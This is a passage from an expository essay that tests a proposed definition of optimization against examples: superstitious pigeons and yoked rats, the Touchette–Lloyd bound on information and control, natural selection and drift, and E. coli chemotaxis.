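The same drift occurs if a timer drops a pellet half the time whatever the rat does, because the rule produces exactly the same numbers. The rat's actions no longer cause any pellets, so the definition's first clause fails, but the rat still ends up with a strong habit.

In "'Superstition' in the Pigeon" (1948), Skinner described giving hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when the food came and so did it more often, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing the next time food came.

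John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and in 1971 published a different account. Their birds mainly pecked just before food arrived. This behaviour varied little from bird to bird and didn't depend much on what the bird had been doing when earlier food arrived. It looks more like the way pigeons behave when they expect food than like accidental learning, so the pigeons are weaker evidence for superstition than people often assume. But the arithmetic of the two-lever rule doesn't depend on the pigeons, and any learner that follows such a rule will still form habits that have no effect.

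In a yoked control, the first rat earns pellets with a working lever and its partner gets the same food at the same times, whatever the partner does. Under the two-lever rule, comparing the two rats isolates the effect of the contingency on average, because the partner's expected change in p is zero. But each partner's p still drifts. Once the first rat is earning pellets on 80% of its choices, the partner's average p(1 − p) halves about every 86 choices. An experimenter needs many partners, because in a long experiment with a single pair, the partner has nearly an even chance of settling on A as firmly as the first rat does.

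The psychologist Russell Church pointed out a less obvious difficulty in 1964. Chance differences between animals can bias the comparison in one direction. Suppose, for example, that food teaches the rats nothing but makes half of them restless. A calm rat always presses 10 times an hour, while a restless one presses 10 times plus once more for every two pellets it gets. If a working lever delivers a pellet for every press, a restless rat with that lever settles at 20 presses, so the rats with working levers average 15. A restless partner presses 20 times if the rat that earns its food is also restless, but only 15 times if that rat is calm. Averaged with the calm partners, this gives 13.75. The rats with working levers therefore press more, although none of them has learned anything about levers.

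A psychologist trying to detect learning would call this a false positive, but the proposed definition may be right to count it as optimization. Pressing produces food, the food leaves a trace in the rat as restlessness, and the restlessness makes the rat press more than it would if pressing didn't produce food. The trace isn't specific to pressing, though, since a restless rat would also run around more. If we want to exclude this rat, we have to add credit assignment to the definition as a separate requirement.

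### Three baselines

The most convenient baseline assumes that the system chooses every available action equally often. Another is the rate at which the system chose the action before learning. A third is the rate at which it would have chosen the action if the consequence pathway had been cut, which an experimenter can estimate from a large group of yoked partners.

Comparing a rat's rate of lever pressing with its own rate before training can show a decrease even when comparing it with the rate of its yoked partners shows an increase. Suppose two rats each have eight possible actions, and each pressed the lever in 10% of spells before training. After training, the first presses in 40% of spells while its yoked partners average 20%, so its rate is higher on both comparisons. The second gets tired over a long session and presses in only 8% of spells by the end, which is below its earlier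 rate but above its partners' 2%.

| Baseline | First rat, pressing in 40% of spells | Tired rat, pressing in 8% of spells |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (12.5% for both) | up 1.7 bits | down 0.6 bits |
| Rate before learning (10% for both) | up 2 bits | down 0.3 bits |
| Rate with the pathway cut (20% and 2%) | up 1 bit | up 2 bits |

If we compare the tired rat's pressing with its rate before learning, the rat seems to have stopped optimizing, although it keeps pressing only because of the food. For the first rat, the same comparison overstates the effect of the consequence pathway, because it attributes the whole increase in pressing to that pathway when the yoked partners also show half of the increase (in bits). The equal-shares figures also depend on how finely we divide the rat's actions.

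The rate with the pathway cut fits the definition best, because the definition is about what the pathway does. It is also the hardest to measure, since we never see the same rat both with and without the pathway. The pathway can be cut in more than one place. A dummy lever removes the food along with the contingency, so the rat also gets hungrier. Yoking keeps the food but lets accidental habits form. A drug that blocks new learning leaves the feeder working and cuts the pathway at the store. Yoking many partners and averaging over them seems the best of these for finding out whether the rat presses because pressing brings food, but the drug is better for finding out whether a store is involved.

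"More often than chance" is a claim about probabilities, so counting presses in one animal can support it but can't establish it by itself. For a process that has happened only once, such as the evolution of a particular species, we have to rely on knowledge of the mechanism or on comparisons with similar cases.

### How much can a store buy?

The store affects how often a system takes an action, and we can also ask how much it helps the system control what happens. John Wentworth, who writes about agent foundations, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, presents a theorem as one of the few results that bear on his question.

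In the simplest example, the live lever, the rat's press, the light and the outcome are each one bit. Before each press, a fair coin decides which of two levers is live. The left lever is 0 and the right lever is 1. The outcome is the exclusive or (XOR) of the live lever and the pressed one, so it is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. Food arrives only when they match. A rat that can't tell which lever is live gets food half the time, whatever it does. If a light shows the live lever, a rat that always presses the lit lever always gets food, and a rat that always presses the unlit one never does. In both cases, one bit of observation makes a completely uncertain outcome certain.

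Touchette and Lloyd use an example with the same structure in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), and also consider a faulty sensor. If the light is wrong one time in ten, it provides only 0.53 bits of information about the live lever, and the uncertainty about the outcome falls by the same amount.

Their general result concerns entropy, which measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to specify a state. Let S be the state of the world before the action, C the controller's action and S′ the state afterwards. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(S) − H(S′). A blind controller acts without any information about S, and a sighted one has some. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is

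ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; C).

ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, and I(S; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. So if a controller reduces entropy by 3 bits more than any blind controller could, its actions must carry at least 3 bits of information about the state.

The proof starts with the occasions on which a sighted controller takes one particular action. On those occasions it does the same thing every time, just as a blind controller would, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over all the actions gives the same limit for someone who knows which action the controller took. Someone who doesn't know is at least as uncertain about the final state. They are also more uncertain about the initial state, by the amount that knowing the action reveals about it, which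 is the mutual information. ΔH_blind covers every starting distribution because the states in which a controller chooses a particular action can be an unusual selection, on which a blind action happens to work especially well.

The exposition illustrates the theorem with a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match and the secret string otherwise. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A blind player can do no better than pick some string other than 00000, which makes 00000 slightly more likely than the other outputs. A player who sees some of the digits can match the secret string more often. For this game ΔH_blind is 1 bit, because a blind player could achieve 1 bit if the secret string were always either 00000 or 11111, with equal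 chances.

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output (bits) | Reduction from 5 bits | The theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The common summary of the theorem, that one bit of information gives at most one bit of control, is true of the total but not of each successive bit. The fifth digit reduces the entropy by another 2.83 bits, because it turns a likely guess into a certain one. A player can also waste information. One who sees all five digits and always enters the opposite of each never matches, and so does worse than a good blind player.

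If all of a controller's information about the state has to pass through a store that holds k bits, then the mutual information I(S; C) is at most k, and the store can add at most k bits to the best blind performance in a single step.

But this depends on measuring optimization by entropy. A channel could deliver a million-bit message if the sender enters the right 50-bit password, and output zeros otherwise. A sender who doesn't know the password will almost never guess it, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average, compared with a million bits for a sender who knows it. Knowing 50 bits therefore gives the sender far more than 50 bits of influence over the output. The theorem still holds because the output is predictable in both cases. It is nearly always zeros without the password, and whatever the sender chose with it. Entropy measures how narrow the range of outcomes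 is, but not how much choice the controller has about where that range lies.

For the same reason, the theorem gives the same score to a rat that always presses the lit lever and a rat that always presses the unlit one. The measure of optimization power in *Optimization* would score them differently because it ranks outcomes. Touchette and Lloyd write in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that limiting entropy is necessary for control but is only part of it. A rat could learn to press the lit lever from the pellets it gets for doing so, but the theorem doesn't cover how a policy came about. Noise-cancelling headphones, an example from the exposition, carry a lot of information about the incoming sound and use it to produce an inverted wave. They don't need to store what inverted waves do, because their designers already knew.

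### Using the same bit again

The theorem covers a single step from one state to the next. A store is useful because it lasts longer than one step, but the accounting becomes difficult over multiple steps.

Suppose the coin is flipped only once, so the same lever always gives food. The rat tries one lever, learns which one works and then gets food on each of its next hundred presses. If we apply the theorem to each press separately, the rat reduces the entropy of the outcome by 1 bit each time, or a hundred bits in all, using the single bit it stored at the start. If we treat the hundred presses as one outcome, the stored bit removes only one bit of entropy. That is all the uncertainty there was, because a rat that picked a lever blindly and kept pressing it would get either a hundred pellets or none. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how much the stored bit helped the rat.

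Touchette and Lloyd meet this problem when they extend the theorem to continuous time. Adding up the mutual information from moment to moment would count old information repeatedly, so they count only what the controller learns beyond what its own past states already contain. For the rat, this count is zero after the first press, because the rat learns nothing new and has no uncertainty left to remove. The method avoids double counting, but it leaves out the stored information even while the rat is using it. Touchette and Lloyd leave the study of controllers with memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

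How long a stored bit stays useful depends on what it describes. Touchette and Lloyd also simulated the control of a chaotic system, in which a number x changes at each step to rx(1 − x). With r near 3.78, the uncertainty about x grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so a controller that can only make small changes to r has to gather at least that much new information at every step to hold x steady. When they switched the controller off after a hundred steps, the instability returned at once. Each measurement of x soon became useless, but the same formula for adjusting r, which depends on how changes in r affect x, worked at every step.

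## Natural selection

A population can meet the definition even if none of its members learns. In *Evolution and Optimality*, the philosopher Sober (1996) imagines a fast zebra in a herd of slow ones. For simplicity, he assumes that each zebra has one parent and inherits that parent's running speed. The fast zebra is better at escaping lions, so on average it leaves more offspring. The share of fast zebras grows each generation until the whole herd is fast.

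In a herd of zebras hunted by lions, the action is running fast, a heritable variant, and its consequence is its effect on reproduction. The herd stores this consequence as the variant's frequency, which affects how many zebras run fast in the next generation because foals inherit their running speed from the zebras that reproduced. The system that optimizes is therefore the herd, not any single zebra. A fast foal has the same genes it would have had if speed were useless against lions, and its body holds no record of a chase, so the lions have affected only how many such foals there are.

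The herd also passes the intervention test, though slowly. If the lions disappeared and fast zebras needed more grass than slow ones, slow zebras would take over, provided some were left. A herd of only fast zebras couldn't respond until a mutation or a migrant brought slow running back, much like the rat that had almost stopped trying its second lever. Unlike the technician who looked at the wiring, the herd can respond only to chases that have already happened. The forum post *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* makes this point about "outer" optimization processes in general, which select on actual consequences and don't model expected ones.

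### From 1% to 50%

A variant's fitness, w, is the average number of offspring that its carriers leave. In a haploid population, where each individual has one copy of each gene, a variant with frequency p has the following frequency in the next generation:

p′ = p × w / w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population.

Suppose slow zebras leave one offspring each on average and fast zebras leave 1.05. If 1% of the herd is fast, the average number of offspring, w̄, is 1.0005, and the next generation is 1.0495% fast. The ratio of fast to slow zebras is easier to follow because it grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation. For the fast share to go from 1% to 50%, this ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. Another 94 generations bring the share to 99%.

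The change in p each generation is 0.05 × p(1 − p) / w̄. Apart from the division by w̄, this has the same form as the two-lever rule, with the difference in fitness in place of the contingency. Unlike the rat, the herd tries both options at once, so a wet year that doubles everyone's offspring doubles both w and w̄, and p′ stays the same.

However, the equation only tracks changes in frequency, and it holds whatever made the numbers of offspring differ. If a flood by chance drowns more slow zebras than fast ones, p rises by the same formula. By-products can spread too, as in Sober's example of the chin, which apparently evolved because it comes with a certain jaw structure, not because chins were useful. The chin resembles the grooming of a rat whose pellet arrived late. The jaw can satisfy the first clause of the definition while the chin fails it, even if their frequencies have changed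 in exactly the same way.

### The chance baseline

The figure of 94 generations assumes a population so large that luck averages out. Luck alone determines what happens to a neutral mutation, one with no effect on reproduction. For example, such a mutation might appear in one member of a haploid population that always has 1,000 members, each with a randomly chosen parent in the previous generation. Eventually the whole population will descend from just one of the 1,000 individuals alive at that time, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. So the mutation has a probability of 0.001 of becoming fixed, meaning that every member carries it, and otherwise it disappears.

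If the mutation instead gives its carriers an advantage s, a standard approximation for the probability of fixation in a population of size N is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In a population of 1,000, a new mutation with a 5% advantage has a probability of about 0.095 of spreading to the whole population. That is 95 times the neutral probability, a rise of 6.6 bits, yet more than nine out of ten such mutations disappear. A lone carrier may easily have no offspring, and a 5% advantage reduces that risk only slightly. Even a mutation that has reached ten copies, or 1% of this population, disappears 37% of the time.

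| Population size | Neutral mutation becomes fixed | With a 5% advantage | Rise over neutral | With a 5% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.6 bits | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 3.3 bits | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 6.6 bits | practically 0 |

Genetic drift, the random change in how common a mutation is, can spread even a harmful mutation to every member of a population. In a population of ten, this happens about 40% as often as it does for a helpful mutation. Increasing the population from 100 to 1,000 doesn't make a helpful mutation more likely to spread to every member. Its advantage over a neutral mutation, measured in bits, grows only because the neutral mutation becomes less likely to spread.

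The neutral mutation corresponds to the yoked rat because it differs from the helpful one only in having no effect on reproduction. A neutral variant sometimes spreads to every member of a species, just as a yoked rat sometimes forms a firm but useless habit, so a variant's presence in every member is weak evidence that it ever did anything. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, notes that most of the human genome seems to be junk, DNA that selection doesn't maintain for any function. He treats neutral evolution as the baseline and selection as the accumulation of information in the genome, which pushes a population away from that baseline.

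The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one measure of such a departure. It takes the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes each outcome's probability, then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under selection. For the helpful mutation in a population of 1,000, the divergence is only about 0.5 bits, because the 6.6-bit rise applies to fewer than one case in ten.

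### Did the virus cause the resistance?

A useful trait can also become common because the environment produces it directly. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, it kills almost all of them, but the few survivors have resistant descendants. In the early twentieth century, bacteriologists disagreed about why. Some thought contact with the virus made the survivors resistant. Others thought a few bacteria had already become resistant by mutation and the virus killed the rest.

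On the mutation hypothesis, the bacteria survived because a mutation had already made them resistant. On the contact hypothesis, they survived for some accidental reason, such as their size or age, and became resistant because they had survived. The first rise in resistance therefore comes from a consequence pathway only on the mutation hypothesis. On the contact hypothesis, a pathway could start only later, when resistance protected the survivors' descendants.

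Testing the descendants can't settle the matter, because they are resistant either way. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, instead measured how much the number of resistant bacteria varied between cultures. They started each culture from at most a few hundred *E. coli*, let it grow to hundreds of millions or more, spread the bacteria on plates already covered with virus, and counted the colonies that grew.

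If contact with the virus causes resistance, the number of resistant bacteria should vary between similar cultures only by chance. Because resistance would be rare and independent in each bacterium, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If mutations happen while the culture is growing, the count depends heavily on when they happen. A mutation ten divisions before the test leaves about a thousand resistant descendants, while one in the last division leaves one or two. Early mutations are rare because there are few bacteria to mutate, but they produce very large counts. Luria and Delbrück compare this to a slot machine that usually pays nothing and occasionally hits the jackpot.

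| What they tested | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| Samples from nine separate cultures | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| 87 whole cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

The ten samples from one culture show that the plating method adds little variation. Across separate cultures, the variance was 45 times the mean in one experiment and 225 times in the other. Of the 87 whole cultures, 29 contained no resistant bacteria and four contained more than 200. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 28.6, the chance that a given culture contained none would be less than one in a trillion.

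The 29 cultures with no resistant bacteria also give an estimate of the mutation rate. If the average number of mutations per culture is m, a fraction e^(−m) of cultures should have none. A third had none, so m is about 1.1, which corresponds to roughly three mutations per billion divisions. The average number of resistant bacteria per culture in the same experiment gives an estimate about five times higher, which Luria and Delbrück attributed to an excess of early mutations.

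They also collected something close to a baseline for this case. Without the virus, resistant and sensitive bacteria divided equally fast, and in an ageing culture the proportion of resistant ones stayed the same even as the sensitive ones began to die. In the 87 cultures, about one bacterium in eight million was resistant before exposure to the virus, and practically every survivor was resistant afterwards, a rise of 23 bits. The rise depends on the virus because resistance gives no advantage without it.

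Luria and Delbrück concluded that the heritable change occurs independently of the virus. They thought it possible, but less likely, that the mutant bacteria don't lose the surface structures the virus attaches to until they come into contact with it. They also left open whether other cases of resistance work the same way.

Mutation proposes variants, and selection promotes the useful ones. The mutation that made a bacterium resistant didn't happen because resistance would be useful. But past selection still affects what mutation can propose, because new variants are modifications of existing ones. Sober mentions the panda's "thumb", a modified wrist bone that pandas use to strip bamboo. A purpose-built tool might have worked better, but pandas could only evolve modifications of the wrists they already had.

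### Multiplicative weights

The haploid update is also a well-known algorithm in computer science. Suppose a forecaster consults several experts every day. She gives each expert a weight and follows each with a probability proportional to that weight. At the end of the day, she multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how good that expert's advice was. If we replace the experts with variants and the factor with fitness, we get p′ = p × w / w̄.

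Chastain (2017), in *The Multiplicative Weight Updates Method for Evolutionary Biology*, extends the match to sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes into new combinations. Each position in the genome is like a player in a game, the variants at that position are its moves, and all the players receive the same payoff, which is the organism's fitness. A variant becomes more common if it does well on average across the combinations it appears in. The match is exact only under weak selection, when the variants differ little in fitness.

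The algorithm is popular because it does almost as well in total as the best single expert, even if an adversary decides how good the advice is each day. To see why this holds for a haploid population, suppose the best variant starts at 1% and the fitness of each variant doesn't depend on how common it is. However the environment changes, the population will end up at least a hundredth as large as if everyone had carried that variant from the start, because the descendants of the original 1% will be that numerous by themselves. Measured in bits, the total shortfall is therefore at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, over any number of generations.

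Chastain adds that the algorithm maximizes a trade-off between cumulative performance and entropy. Suppose fast and slow zebras start at equal frequencies. After 20 generations with a 5% advantage, 73% of the herd is fast. The average fitness would be higher if all of it were. The share that the herd actually reaches is the value of p that maximizes

p × 20 × ln 1.05 + H(p),

where the first term is the average accumulated advantage and H(p) is the entropy of the mix in natural-log units. The first term alone would favour p = 1, and the second alone would favour p = 0.5. As generations pass, the first term grows and the best p moves towards 1. So there is a quantity that the process maximizes, but it includes a reward for variety, and it changes every generation.

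The match leaves out mutation, so no variant can appear that wasn't there at the start. It also assumes an infinite population, which never loses a variant. The share of slow zebras can shrink to one in a billion in such a population and recover when the lions leave, but a herd of 1,000 would have no slow zebras left by then.

### Fitness as a likelihood

Bayes' rule has the same form. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood (the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true) and divided by the overall probability of the data. Variants correspond to hypotheses, their frequencies to probabilities, and fitness to likelihood.

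Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, turn this correspondence into a definition. They want to avoid a familiar circularity. If fitness just means the number of offspring, it is empty to explain a variant's success in leaving offspring by its fitness. They define the fitness of variant s in environment e as

w_s(e) = A(e) × p(e|s),

where p(e|s) is the probability that the variant, treated as a model of the world, assigns to that environment. A(e) is a scale factor that is the same for all variants.

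Their simplest example has two tasks and two environments. Individuals leave two offspring if their task suits the environment and half an offspring on average if it doesn't. Dividing these numbers by A = 5/2 gives likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, so each variant is in effect a forecast that its own environment will occur 80% of the time. If the variants start at equal frequencies, one generation in environment 1 brings variant 1 to 80%, and then one generation in environment 0 brings it back to 50%.

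Suppose environment 1 occurs 70% of the time. Variant 1 then doubles in 70% of generations and halves in the rest, so it grows by an average of 0.4 bits per generation. Bettencourt and colleagues show that such a growth rate has three parts. For variant 1, they are 1.32 bits from the scale factor, minus 0.88 bits for the unpredictability of the environment, minus 0.04 bits for the gap between its forecast of 80% and the true 70%. Variant 0 has the same first two parts, but its forecast is worse and subtracts 0.84 bits, so variant 0 shrinks by an average of 0.4 bits per generation while variant 1 grows.

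The paper concludes that in the long run the mix of tasks mirrors the environment, which here would mean 70% and 30%. This seems to require individuals to match their task to the current environment. If they inherit their task instead, variant 1 takes over completely, because its advantage compounds.

The definition also makes it hard to represent the fast zebra's advantage. The probabilities that a variant assigns to all possible environments must sum to one, so a variant can't have a higher likelihood than its rival in every environment. If there is only one environment, both variants must assign it a probability of one, so their fitnesses are equal. To give fast zebras a 5% advantage, the modeller has to add another environment, perhaps one that never occurs, in which they do worse.

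The definition avoids circularity only if the likelihoods come from somewhere other than the offspring counts. In the task example, Bettencourt and colleagues start with the payoffs and rescale them into probabilities. A model of how leg length affects escapes from lions would be a better test.

The match with Bayes' rule, like the match with multiplicative weights, assumes selection without mutation or drift. It also leaves out causation, which matters more for the definition of optimization. A hypothesis that predicted rain becomes more probable when it rains, although it didn't cause the rain. A trait such as running fast spreads because of its effects, but Bayes' rule can't distinguish it from a by-product such as the chin.

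### Does selection optimize?

Light passing from air into water follows the path that takes the least time. Sober uses this example to separate reaching an extreme from optimizing. Physicists can predict the path by finding a minimum, but a short travel time doesn't benefit the light or anything else, and it isn't why the light takes that path. He thinks the laws of natural selection don't involve benefit or harm either. But the traits that selection produces evolve because they are good for the individuals that have them. The consequence pathway separates the two cases in the same way, without requiring us to say what is good for a zebra. Running fast becomes more common among zebras because of its effects, while a ray's travel time has no such influence on later rays.

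Selection can reduce a population's average fitness, although people often say that it maximizes fitness. In another of Sober's examples, lions find herds by looking for dust, which fast zebras kick up more of, and then chase the slow zebras first. Fast zebras therefore always do better than slow ones in the same herd, but every zebra does worse as the herd gets faster. Suppose a slow zebra's fitness falls steadily from 1.1 in a slow herd to 0.9 in a fast one, while a fast zebra always leaves 5% more offspring than a slow one. The update depends only on the ratio of the fitnesses, so fast zebras still take about 94 generations to go from 1% to 50% of the herd. By the time every zebra is fast, a herd that used to grow by 10% per generation is shrinking by 5.5%.

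Biologists who use optimality models can accept this. Sober explains that they claim only that the fittest available variant evolves, so they don't expect zebras to evolve machine guns. Longer leg bones make an animal faster but break more easily, so if long, strong bones aren't available, biologists model whether long, weak bones or short, strong ones are better. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) describes how the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked colleagues who treated each trait as separately optimized for its current function. Sober thinks that they were right about careless reasoning but that trade-offs and by-products don't refute the claim about available variants.

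Drift and genetics can sometimes keep the trait with the best consequences from spreading to a whole population. Suppose the fastest zebras are those with two different versions of a gene, one from each parent. On average, only half the foals of two such parents have the same combination, and the rest get two copies of one version or the other. If fitness is 1 for the fastest type and 0.9 and 0.8 for the other two, the share of foals of the fastest type settles at 44%. Zebras pass on genes rather than running speeds, so the speed with the best consequences can fail to spread to the whole herd. Sober thinks it is an open question how often such obstacles matter, and that it has to be settled trait by trait.

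Optimality models can still make good predictions. Ronald Fisher asked how parents should divide their investment between sons and daughters to have the most grandchildren. The scarcer sex brings more grandchildren for the same investment, so the population should settle at equal investment in each. Because boys die slightly more often than girls, this predicts slightly more boys at birth and equal numbers by the time parents stop caring for them. At equal investment, no parent does better than any other, but the mix is stable because any departure from it would again make one sex bring more grandchildren.

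An optimality model predicts which trait a population will end up with, but omits most of the process by which the trait spread. *Optimality Explanations* (Rice, 2012) discusses the view that such models are censored causal explanations, which omit some of the causes, and argues for an alternative. The consequence pathway is a claim about how the trait spread, so a correct prediction of the end point can support it but can't replace evidence about that process.

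Running fast meets all four clauses of the definition even in the dusty herd, and none of the clauses mentions a maximum. It seems better to say that selection optimizes in both herds and to treat the effect on average fitness as a separate question. If optimization also had to improve something, fast running would count as optimization when lions find herds at random but not when they look for dust, even though the same change in the herd happens in the same way at the same speed.

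Without a maximum, natural selection doesn't have to settle down. Suppose variant A outbreeds B, B outbreeds C, and C outbreeds A. When B is common, A spreads. Then C spreads at A's expense, then B at C's, and the cycle repeats. Each variant spreads because of its effect on reproduction, and its spread makes the next variant's possible. Whether A is more common than an equal share depends on the period measured, because A can be far above a third of the population for a few generations but may average about a third over many cycles.

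## Bacteria that swim toward food

A single cell of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* responds to the effects of its own swimming within seconds, whereas a herd of zebras takes generations to respond to the effects of running fast. When the cell swims toward a higher concentration of certain chemicals, called attractants, it tends to keep going the same way. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

An *E. coli* cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and has about six thin filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a more or less random new direction. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gives average lengths of about a second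 for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble. The cell can't steer, but it can change how long it runs before tumbling.

### Comparing now with a few seconds ago

Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that it would be hard for a cell to find its way by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. In a gradient that bacteria respond to strongly, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by only one part in 10,000. At a concentration where chemotaxis still works, a small volume of liquid near either end holds about 60 attractant molecules, and that number fluctuates randomly by about 13%.

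Macnab and Koshland tested whether bacteria instead compare concentrations over time. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They mixed a stream of bacteria with a second stream of liquid, which changed the concentration of serine, an attractant, in about 0.2 seconds. Then they watched the cells swim in the mixture, where the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared front with back would have detected no difference.

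| Change in serine (millimolar) | Swimming just afterwards | Time to return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.76 | Unusually smooth and straight | Up to 5 minutes for some increases |
| 1 to 0.24 | Frequent tumbles | About 12 seconds |
| None | Normal | No change to recover from |

In a blind test, two observers correctly classified each of the 15 cases they saw as an increase, a decrease or no change in concentration. The cells swam at about the same speed, 27 to 29 micrometres per second, in constant concentrations of 0, 0.01 and 1 millimolar, so they were responding to the change in concentration rather than its level. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary "memory", meaning that they retain and use information about past events. They suggested that this memory needs two processes, a fast one that tracks the present concentration and a slow one that lags behind.

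A swimming cell never meets such abrupt changes, because diffusion smooths them out. In the same year, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published tracks of freely swimming *E. coli*, made with a microscope that automatically followed one cell at a time. Lecuit reproduces two of them in *Chemotaxis 1*. In one, a normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. In the other, a mutant that couldn't perform chemotaxis swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run. Normal cells in a gradient made longer runs than usual when they happened to be heading up it, but their runs down it were no shorter.

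Macnab and Koshland had inferred that cells tumble more often when the concentration falls. The two results are compatible because the drop from 1 to 0.24 millimolar was sudden, and Berg explains that cells do not respond to a decrease that is gradual enough. He calls *E. coli* an "optimist" for this reason. The asymmetry happens to fit the proposed definition of optimization, which covers only actions that become more frequent.

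Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg (1986) measured how far back in time the comparison reaches. They attached cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and released pulses of attractant, some as short as 0.02 seconds, from a tiny pipette nearby. After a pulse, the motor spent more time than usual turning counterclockwise for about a second, then less than usual for about three seconds, which exactly cancelled the increase, and then returned to normal.

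The effects of small pulses add up, so this curve predicts the response to any gentle change. The cell in effect takes the average concentration over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. If the concentration is constant, the difference is zero. If the concentration rises by one unit per second, and all moments within each period count equally, the difference is two units, and the run tends to last longer.

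The route from swimming to a longer run goes through a short chain of molecules, which *Estimating cellular parameters through optimization procedures* outlines:

1. The cell swims up the gradient, and more attractant binds to receptors on its surface.
2. This makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, less active.
3. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. With less of this modified CheY, the motors keep turning counterclockwise for longer and the tumble comes later.
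4. Meanwhile, an enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually makes CheA more active again. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them.

Methylation takes seconds, so the methyl groups store a record of the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the concentration now. CheA activity depends on both, so it reflects the difference between the past and present concentrations.

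Mutants show that the methylation record matters. In cells without CheR and CheB, a pulse still makes the motor turn counterclockwise more, but the later decrease doesn't happen. These cells respond to the concentration without subtracting its recent value. In *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, the experimenters replaced the methylation sites on the aspartate receptor with alanine, which can't take a methyl group, and the cells didn't respond to gradients at any concentration tested. But the record needn't be perfectly accurate. According to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, cells climb serine gradients quickly even though their tumbling doesn't return exactly to its normal rate.

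Some bacteria don't need this record. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* describes bacteria that crawl on surfaces and can compare concentrations across their own bodies, so they could head for food without storing anything about their last movement. Reaching the top of a gradient therefore doesn't by itself show that a bacterium has a consequence pathway. The evidence that *E. coli* has one comes from the pulses and the mutants.

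### Half a bit a minute

A cell would need one bit of information per run to know for certain whether the concentration was rising or falling. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) found in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* that cells get far less in shallow gradients. They held cells still, raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10%, and measured how strongly CheA activity responded and how much it fluctuated when the concentration was constant. They combined these results with tracks of swimming cells to estimate how much information CheA activity carries about the changes a cell meets as it swims.

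If the concentration rises by about a fifth per millimetre, their figures give 0.009 bits per second, or roughly half a bit per minute. Cells still drift up such a gradient at about 0.9 micrometres per second, about 4% of their swimming speed. They can do this because slight delays in tumbling on the way up add up over hundreds of runs, so no single tumble has to be well timed.

Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest drift possible at a given information rate. This maximum grows with the square root of the rate, so quadrupling the rate doubles it. At a hundredth of a bit per second, the maximum is about 6% of swimming speed. *E. coli* reached about two thirds of the maximum for the information it had, so it wastes fairly little of that information.

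A cell's movements are correlated with the changes in concentration it meets even if the cell never responds to them, because swimming causes the changes. In their calculation, Mattingly and colleagues therefore separated the influence of swimming on the signal from the influence of the signal on swimming. The first corresponds to the definition's causal link and is present even in a mutant that ignores attractants. The second, which that mutant lacks, corresponds to the stored trace affecting later choices.

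The cell gets so little information mainly because of noise inside it, especially slow fluctuations in CheA activity that last around ten seconds. Physics also sets a limit, because attractant molecules reach the cell at random, and in the 1970s Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to that limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated the limit and compared it with measurements from single cells. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* captures about a hundredth of the available information or less, with a share of about 1.4% at the concentration where it did best. In steeper gradients the share rises to about 10%, but mostly because the physical limit levels off, so even a poor sensor can do reasonably well.

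### What does the cell do more often?

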